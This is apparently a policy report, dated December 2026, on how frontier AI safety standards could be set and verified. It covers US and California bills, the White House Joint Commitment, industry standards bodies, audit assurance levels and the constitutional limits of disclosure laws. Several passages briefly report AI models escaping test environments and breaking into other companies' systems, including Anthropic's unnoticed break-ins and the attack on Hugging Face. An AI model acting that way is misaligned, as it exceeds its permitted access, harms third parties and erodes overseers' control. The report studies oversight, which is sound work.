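No American proposal for a federal standard has become law. The first of the current bills began as part of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Under that version, licensed private verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework kept catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

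Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, fits the coalition's demands most closely. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that AI companies "write their own rules" even though their models have escaped from tests and hacked other firms. Maloy, the only Republican currently backing any of the three bills, argues more mildly that developers ought to show they have "done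 their homework" before their systems are widely used.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | A new Commerce Department regulator sets up evaluations, but there are no binding federal safety standards | A new Commerce Department regulator sets up evaluations for a licensing system | The government sets binding safety standards |
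| What developers must provide | Models for outside evaluation; the July version also covered incident reports and risk disclosures | Models for evaluation and approval before release | Safety frameworks, incident reports, and models for testing before internal or external use |
| Who verifies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
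| Main sanction | The government can block dangerous models | A model cannot go on release without approval | The government can block release; civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the coalition's minimum demand, because a public regulator would organise the checking but not set a binding level of safety. It might still improve disclosure, since a verifier with access to non-public evidence could notice results that a developer had left out. The MONITOR Act gives the government the most direct control over release. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would write the standard and do the testing itself.

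A fourth proposal, an AI transparency bill, concentrates on disclosure. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, announced it on 24 September. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The FTC polices unfair competition and consumer deception, and has long experience of deciding whether a company's statements mislead people. But judging whether a biological-weapons test supports a claim of low risk would require quite different expertise.

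#### Whether an agency could do the work

All three Commerce Department proposals depend on an agency that can keep up with developers. The department already has a small body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a commentary on a different proposal for government checks before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Without enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release, CAISI would have to either delay models it had not examined or let them through.

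The problem may be more manageable than it sounds, because there are few enough frontier laboratories for a government to place a team inside each. According to the same commentary, there are roughly five, and at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. However, the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use, and developers may use many versions of a model internally that they never sell. The number of evaluators needed depends on how many of those versions count as new models.

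Lack of access is easier to fix than lack of staff. An agency that relies on developers' goodwill sees only what they choose to show it, but a statute can give the agency's evaluators access to developers' premises and set penalties for obstructing them.

The SAFE AI Act's timetable is a more serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt models, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In 2026, OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. Even if Congress passed the Act early in 2027, its safety standards might first apply to models several generations later.

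The case for a public authority also depends on whether officials want to use their powers. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as enough to ban fully automated AI research, but the draft, as they describe it, does not require CAISI to use either power. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, out of concern about overregulation. An administration with that attitude could leave the strongest parts of the law unused, in which case an enforced framework written by developers might do more good.

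#### Federal standards and state laws

Supporters of public standards disagree about which government should write them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) discusses another frontier AI framework, proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell. Londono argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules, and regards a patchwork of state laws as costly, confusing and self-defeating.

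Congress has moved away from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Great American AI Act draft would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, it would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while generally leaving states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. None of the three bills under consideration in December would preempt stronger state laws.

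The patchwork of state laws has not been much of a burden so far, because New York and Illinois built on California's law and developers can reuse much of the same paperwork. The objection will carry more weight if the states diverge. But preemption could replace stronger state laws with a weak federal one. The coalition's letter asks Congress to set a strong minimum and let states add to it. Companies might then face several sets of rules, but they could not use federal law to escape the strictest.

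Congress is unlikely to settle the question soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

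### California's plan for evaluators inside companies

California may act sooner. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. Her office justifies the change in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) on the grounds that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies' voluntary statements.

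AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the kinds of loss of control seen that summer. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services would gain the power to issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the office could also suspend a model's training, use or release.

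The largest developers would have to admit evaluators assigned by the state, which would change whom the evaluators answer to. Evaluators now usually audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*), and conflicts of interest are among the problems California is trying to solve. An evaluator who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. State assignment would remove much of that pressure, although an evaluator who spends years inside one company may still come to share its assumptions.

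Embedded evaluators could also address a weakness of written disclosure standards, which is that a report covers only the tests the developer chose to write up. An evaluator inside the company can watch the tests as they run, see which ones the developer abandoned and check that the version tested is the version released. Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months, and an evaluator with access to the logs might have found them earlier. Whether the public learned anything would then depend on what the evaluator was required to report and to whom.

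A companion bill, SB 27 by Senator Josh Becker, would extend disclosure from safety claims to the use of computing power. Developers would publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent body would verify the figures. A company that said safety was its priority would have to show how much computing power it used for safety. The bill would also go well beyond disclosure by letting the Office of Emergency Services cap the computing power devoted to frontier research and development.

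Costly rules can help the companies they are meant to restrain. A large developer can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor can, and may welcome a rule that keeps the competitor out. Some large companies support stricter law. Newsweek quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as writing that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. His support is consistent with both sincere concern and commercial advantage, so it is weak evidence for either motive.

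A better test of favouritism is who would bear the costs. AB 1 reserves its strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so it can miss a company that has raised billions from investors but sold very little. In *RTFB*, a commentary on both California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) answers the charge of favouritism by arguing that the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories and would actively disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would escape these duties.

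The reply is less convincing for developers just above the spending threshold. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, and some of its duties would apply to every developer above that level. Embedded evaluators would probably take up a far larger share of the budget at a company spending $150 million a year than at Google. Licensing would add to the disadvantage, because a small developer waiting for approval may have no other model to sell. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having the state pay for the evaluators or by scaling the duties to a model's capabilities, but a fixed spending threshold does neither.

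## The view that industry bodies and private auditors should set the standard

Legislatures have moved more slowly than the technology, which is the main argument for letting private bodies set the standard. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but it does not apply until 2028. Six AI companies promised in September to hire outside auditors and have since agreed to do so by the end of the year.

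Private auditors could also gain knowledge that no single developer has. An auditor that examined several companies would see which tests caught dangers that other tests missed, and could use that knowledge with later clients without publishing anyone's secrets. A public agency could do the same, but it would first have to compete with developers for staff.

A company can apply one private standard wherever it operates, while a government's rules apply only within its jurisdiction. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and other developers agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development after a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text, and the negotiations took about two months, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.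 But general principles are much easier to agree on than tests, and an auditor could do little with a commitment to a "human-centred approach".

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework, whereas this position would have an industry body set criteria for all its members. A developer can weaken its own framework alone, but to avoid a common standard it would have to leave the body or persuade the other members to weaken the standard.

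### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The most prominent private arrangement so far is a short document that President Trump and six company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text, much of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

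- internal controls that track what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

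The wording about hacking responds to recent events. Three of the signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The board committee addresses a known weakness of internal safety teams, which can do little if executives can ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who received the same warnings could overrule the executives if they were independent in practice and understood the warnings.

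Trump published the accord on Truth Social, so anyone can read the promises, but companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* points out. The auditor's report goes to the board, so a customer who doubts a claim in a system card learns nothing more from the accord unless the company decides to publish. The accord also lacks most of what a disclosure standard needs, including a required test, a way to determine that a claim is false, and a penalty.

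#### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump himself called the accord "morally binding". American courts generally do not enforce a promise that rests on moral obligation alone. Someone suing over a broken promise normally has to show that they gave something in return for it or reasonably relied on it. The promise's terms must also be definite enough for a judge to apply. The government gave the companies nothing specific in exchange, and a court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were "robust". Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

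The promise could still become legally enforceable indirectly. If a large developer copied the accord's audit commitment into its framework under SB 53 and then broke it, California could seek a penalty. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor might also face legal claims for deceiving customers or investors.

The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg spoke of it in the same way. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as treating the job as done. The text is consistent with both views. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but sets no date or condition for doing so.

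#### The December deadlines

The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
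| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to examine whether the company is keeping its commitments |

These dates are voluntary too. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House described them as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor.

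A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to adopt minimum standards, and it can write those internal standards itself. The first auditors may therefore have little to check against. An auditor hired early could help the company write better standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

### A standards body for the industry

A body that wrote common criteria could solve part of this problem. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued that testing frontier models requires an approach that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", and proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

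The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would test advanced models before companies deploy them. This goes further than the Joint Commitment, under which an auditor may examine a company's controls without testing any particular model before release. If the body used the same tests on every model, outsiders could compare developers' claims, which they can rarely do when each company designs its own evaluations.

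But FINRA's power depends on public law. Most American brokers have to belong to it, so a broker that dislikes a ruling cannot resign and keep trading. A developer could leave a voluntary AI body as soon as the body found the developer's new model unsafe. The remaining members would then face the competitive pressure that a common standard was supposed to remove. Hassabis's proposal therefore probably needs either a statute that makes membership compulsory or customers and insurers who refuse to deal with companies outside the body.

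Competition law may also be an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to delay risky products can look like an agreement to restrict supply. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Sharing test methods is likely to raise fewer problems than agreeing on when each company may release a model, but a standard that never affects a release would do little to reduce the pressure to release too early.

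### What a frontier AI audit would examine

Even a well-designed standards body would need auditors, and people use the word "audit" for anything from a few weeks of testing to a permanent presence inside a company. Miles Brundage and colleagues tried to define the term more precisely in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads an institute that promotes such audits.

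Under their proposal, auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification can begin before anyone has agreed on a standard. METR did something similar when it examined Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Evaluation requires criteria from somewhere else, so auditing alone cannot settle who should write them.

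The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the security of models and data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI products. Auditors would examine the company as well as the model, because a model that performs well in tests may still be dangerous if thieves can steal its weights or if managers routinely override the safety team.

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1, which roughly matches the best current practice, is a time-limited audit of a particular system in which the auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, auditors get more access to internal information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the organisation as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to be reliable even if the company tries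 to deceive the auditor. They require much deeper and more continuous access, and AAL-4 is supposed to be rigorous enough for countries to rely on it in an international agreement.

Harrow, the hypothetical company that called its model "low risk" despite worrying test results, would face quite different chances of exposure at each level. In an AAL-1 audit, Harrow could hand over only the good results. The auditor might find the danger through its own tests, but would not necessarily learn that Harrow already knew about it. An AAL-2 auditor could read internal documents and ask staff which tests they had run. An auditor at the higher levels would assume that Harrow might have hidden or altered the records, and would need an independent way to check that they were complete.

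Readers could tell from a published level how much assurance an audit provides, which they cannot tell from the words "independently audited". The Joint Commitment specifies no level, so a company could satisfy its wording with an examination close to AAL-1, and most customers could not tell it from a much more thorough one. Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but the two highest levels require methods that auditors have not yet developed. For now, private auditing is therefore better at finding mistakes and weak arguments than at detecting deliberate deception by a developer.

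Audits can also go out of date quickly. Developers can replace their leading models within months, so a yearly report could describe a model that most customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to update their conclusions as systems change. That would solve the problem, but an auditor with continuous access also spends more time with its client and earns more from it.

### Certification in return for protection from liability

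Developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding audit if they gain nothing from it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a reward in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His plan would have a government body license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (claims for damages) when customers misused their models to harm someone.

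This arrangement is meant to combine private expertise with a public check. The certifiers would write the technical standards and could revise them without waiting for a legislature. The government would supervise the certifiers and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored its clients' violations. Several certifiers could hold licences at once, so they could try different methods, and a poor standard would not bind the whole industry.

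The reward could be valuable. Anthropic warned prospective investors in 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. Protection from some of those claims might persuade a developer to accept an audit it would otherwise refuse. The reward would not cover everything. For example, the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models during a test, not from a customer's misuse.

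Competition between certifiers could also lower standards. If two organisations offered the same legal protection, a developer would be tempted to choose the more lenient one. The government's power to withdraw a licence would counter this only if officials examined the certifiers' work closely enough to recognise leniency. Officials would then need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to let them do without, though they could concentrate on a few certifiers and a sample of their audits.

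Under Ball's plan, someone harmed by a criminal who used a certified model might also be unable to recover damages from the developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the crime. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues instead that the risks of AI can be reduced only through "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. The disagreement depends largely on how good certification would be, because a rigorous audit might prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits, while a weak one would remove that threat without doing much to prevent harm.

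### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

All of these arrangements can give the auditor a reason to be lenient, because the audited company is usually its customer. This pressure is unusually strong in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An AI auditor with three customers might not survive losing one, which is a much smaller risk for an accounting firm with thousands.

An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Industrial plants there ordinarily chose and paid their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the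 researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The result supports barring AI developers from choosing or paying their auditors. It is less clear that the whole reform would work for safety claims. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and show that an auditor's figure was false. A second AI auditor could rerun a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether misalignment risk is "low". Assigned auditors would therefore help most where developers disclose their exact tests and results, so that others can repeat the tests.

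Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers and work under standard terms of engagement, which would prevent companies from shopping for a sympathetic auditor or restricting what the auditor examines. People would have to wait before moving between audit work and jobs at developers. They also encourage new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

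Disclosure of financial ties is the easiest of these to introduce, but it tells readers about a conflict of interest without removing it. Payment through a common fund would do more. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment could set up such a fund themselves, with an outside body assigning the auditors, without a change in the law. The December deadlines do not require this arrangement. If companies choose auditors individually by the end of the year, they may find it harder to agree on a common system later, because each will have a contract and a working relationship to protect.

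Trump has suggested a different remedy. He told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have the expertise to recognise a misleading claim and a commercial reason to expose it. But they rarely have access to one another's internal evidence, and a company that criticises a competitor's weak audit invites criticism of its own audits.

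### Who would write the criteria

Even a completely independent auditor could approve an unsafe model if the industry had written lenient criteria. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, raises this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Nguyen thinks that self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety, decide what to measure and judge the results.

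Nguyen expects the companies to focus on whether AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and whether people can control it. National security officials might also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups might ask whether it leaks sensitive personal information. A developer could pass all of the industry's tests without checking for either risk.

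The proposed solution is to widen the membership to include government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models, all of which would advise on the standards alongside the developers. If the body rejected their advice, the new members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to a board with public-interest directors who can watch for capture by a few firms. A body centred on six developers would start without either protection.

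These proposals would make it harder for developers to adopt weak criteria quietly. But the outside members would only advise, so the developers could still outvote them. Much would depend on whether the government overseer could change a standard or only comment on it. Nguyen expects the administration's task force to offer voluntary guidance at first and later consider whether the government needs stronger powers over the industry body.

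The Cato Institute is more favourable to the industry's approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary accord cannot displace state law, so the signatories must still comply with California's law and, from January 2027, with New York's and Illinois's.

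## The case against compulsory safety disclosure

Companies can challenge compulsory disclosure laws in court. xAI, which signed the Joint Commitment, is suing to strike down AB 2013, California's law on training data. The lawsuit does not concern safety claims, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois.

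xAI argues that the state is unlawfully compelling it to speak and destroying its trade secrets. Other critics object that disclosure often changes nothing, or that governments lack the means to make it work. They don't all want the same thing. Some want no mandate at all, while others consider disclosure too weak and want performance standards.

### Disclosure that changes nothing

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by a group at Stanford University, describes three fallacies behind disclosure laws. The group studied rules on training data, so its argument applies to safety claims only where the two kinds of disclosure work the same way.

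The first fallacy is a "specification gap" between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. An artist or patient who wants to know whether a developer used her own data cannot find out from that statement. She would need a way to query the dataset, which no current policy requires.

SB 53 has a similar gap. It is meant to reduce catastrophic risk but lets large developers publish only summaries of their assessments. A reader of such a summary could learn that Harrow, the hypothetical company, had considered biological weapons and judged the risk low, but not whether that judgement was sound. This gap is probably easier to close than the one in AB 2013, because a law could require developers to disclose the evidence for their judgements without making them reveal a secret dataset.

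The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. The Stanford group's example is American food labelling. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

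Food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has only a few frontier developers to deal with, so volume is less of a problem for safety claims. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem than it is for food regulators, because misalignment risk is much harder to measure than the vitamin C in a product.

Even accurate disclosures can leave an "impact gap" if nobody changes their behaviour. American home buyers, for example, face some 50 disclosure forms, too many to understand. Consumers may also have no better product to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also respond by over-reporting. After a rule on labelling sesame as an allergen, more foods listed sesame, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for omitting it. A developer could similarly declare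 every new model high-risk and keep releasing them, until nobody could tell from the label which models were dangerous.

The point about confused consumers matters less for safety claims, whose main readers are officials, investors and business customers, but the lack of alternatives matters more. If every leading model has dangerous cyber capabilities, a bank that wants a leading model can't avoid them by changing supplier.

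There is also evidence that compulsory disclosure can work. In a November 2026 ruling on two Californian climate laws, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, credited studies in which companies that had to report their own emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 per cent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Emissions reports are a closer comparison for AI safety disclosure than food labels because investors read them. But catastrophic risk, unlike carbon emissions, has no agreed unit in which a company could measure its progress from year to year.

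The three fallacies are therefore better reasons to write disclosure laws carefully than to reject them. The Stanford group reaches much the same conclusion and recommends that each law have a clear objective and a standard reporting format, and that it help intermediaries such as researchers and journalists interpret the results.

### Whether governments could make disclosure work

A law can also fail because nobody is able to carry it out. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine four common proposals for regulating AI. For each, they ask whether the technology needed to comply exists and whether the government has the capacity to implement the rule. They find difficulties with all four:

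| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The required information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need the expertise to identify and verify what matters | It may defeat its own purpose or burden companies disproportionately |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Volume, evasion and coordination between agencies | It may undermine independent evaluation |
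| Licensing | Standards that suit every application are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement | It may protect established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Auditors may not be independent | It is expensive |

One example is a rule that AI systems must explain their predictions. Existing methods do not work well on the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method to use, and producing explanations can make a system less accurate. A safety law could have a similar flaw if it required each developer to disclose the probability that its model would cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows how to calculate that number.

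Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule may target the wrong thing. They wrote when people feared that chatbots would help amateurs make biological weapons, and they found that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those in a widely reported study of chatbots. That comparison involved models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Their broader point still holds, because a disclosure rule for AI developers does nothing about the suppliers of the materials and laboratory equipment needed to make a weapon.

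The essay's finding that no agency was well placed to audit AI is also partly out of date, since CAISI now tests frontier models. The essay supports some disclosure, recommending reporting of adverse events and public oversight of private audits. Two of its writers, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped write the California Report.

By their two tests, incident reports are more feasible than risk assessments. A developer doesn't have to settle any scientific dispute to report that its model broke into another company's system. But it can report only what it notices, and Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins for months.

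### Harm from publishing too much

Guha and colleagues expect a rule to expose more conflicts between its goals as it becomes more concrete. In safety disclosure, the sharpest conflict is between openness and security. If Harrow published the exact prompts that had got its model to help with a biological weapon, anyone could try them on that model, or on a rival's model with weaker filters.

Competitors may also benefit from what a developer publishes. In its complaint, xAI called California's AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract.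 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, replies that the law requires a "high-level summary" and leaves datasets, algorithms and source code private.

Safety tests are probably less valuable to competitors than training data, because copying a test for biological misuse would not give a rival a better product. The danger from criminals is harder to dismiss, and the two main ways lawmakers can reduce it both have drawbacks for the public.

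SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive parts of a document before publishing it. Readers can't tell whether a gap hides a dangerous method or an embarrassing result. Harrow could remove its worrying test results on grounds of public safety, and might be partly right. SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, but the explanation may be incomplete, and no outsider routinely compares the redacted version with the full one. A stricter law could have an auditor or official read the full text and confirm that each redaction is justified. It could also require developers to publish the conclusion of every test, even when they withhold the method.

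With confidential filing, the developer sends information to an authority that keeps it secret. Officials can see details that would be unsafe to publish, but everyone else has to trust the officials. Under SB 53, for example, a journalist can't use the public records law to find out whether the Office of Emergency Services received an alarming report and ignored it. Outside experts can't correct the officials' mistakes, and customers and investors can't react to the information. A government archive of every developer's weaknesses would also be an attractive target for spies.

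Some information is dangerous only for a while. A developer could report a faulty filter to the authority at once and publish the details after repairing it, so the public would only have to wait for them. Delayed publication would not work for instructions that help people make weapons, which stay dangerous after the developer has fixed its model.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that courts use:

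- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

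Whether a disclosure law survives therefore depends heavily on what a judge considers commercial and uncontroversial. The Supreme Court made the second question harder in 2018, when it struck down a Californian law requiring notices at crisis pregnancy centres and held that abortion was far from uncontroversial. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic risk from AI.

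By December 2026, courts had made preliminary rulings on several of California's disclosure laws:

| What companies must disclose | Court | Test | Did the court block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How social media companies define and handle categories such as hate speech (AB 587) | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict | Yes |
| Risks that online services pose to children | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Strict | Yes |
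| Summaries of AI training data (AB 2013) | District court, March 2026 | Intermediate | No; xAI has appealed |
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (SB 253) | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Intermediate | No |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties (SB 253) | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict | Yes |
| Financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 | Strict | Yes |

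In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media case, Judge Smith (2024) held that the reports on content categories were not commercial speech. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. Like those terms, a developer's safety framework is the company's own policy, which helps the legal case for SB 53. But the comparison is imperfect because SB 53 also requires large developers to write a framework and lists ten topics for it.

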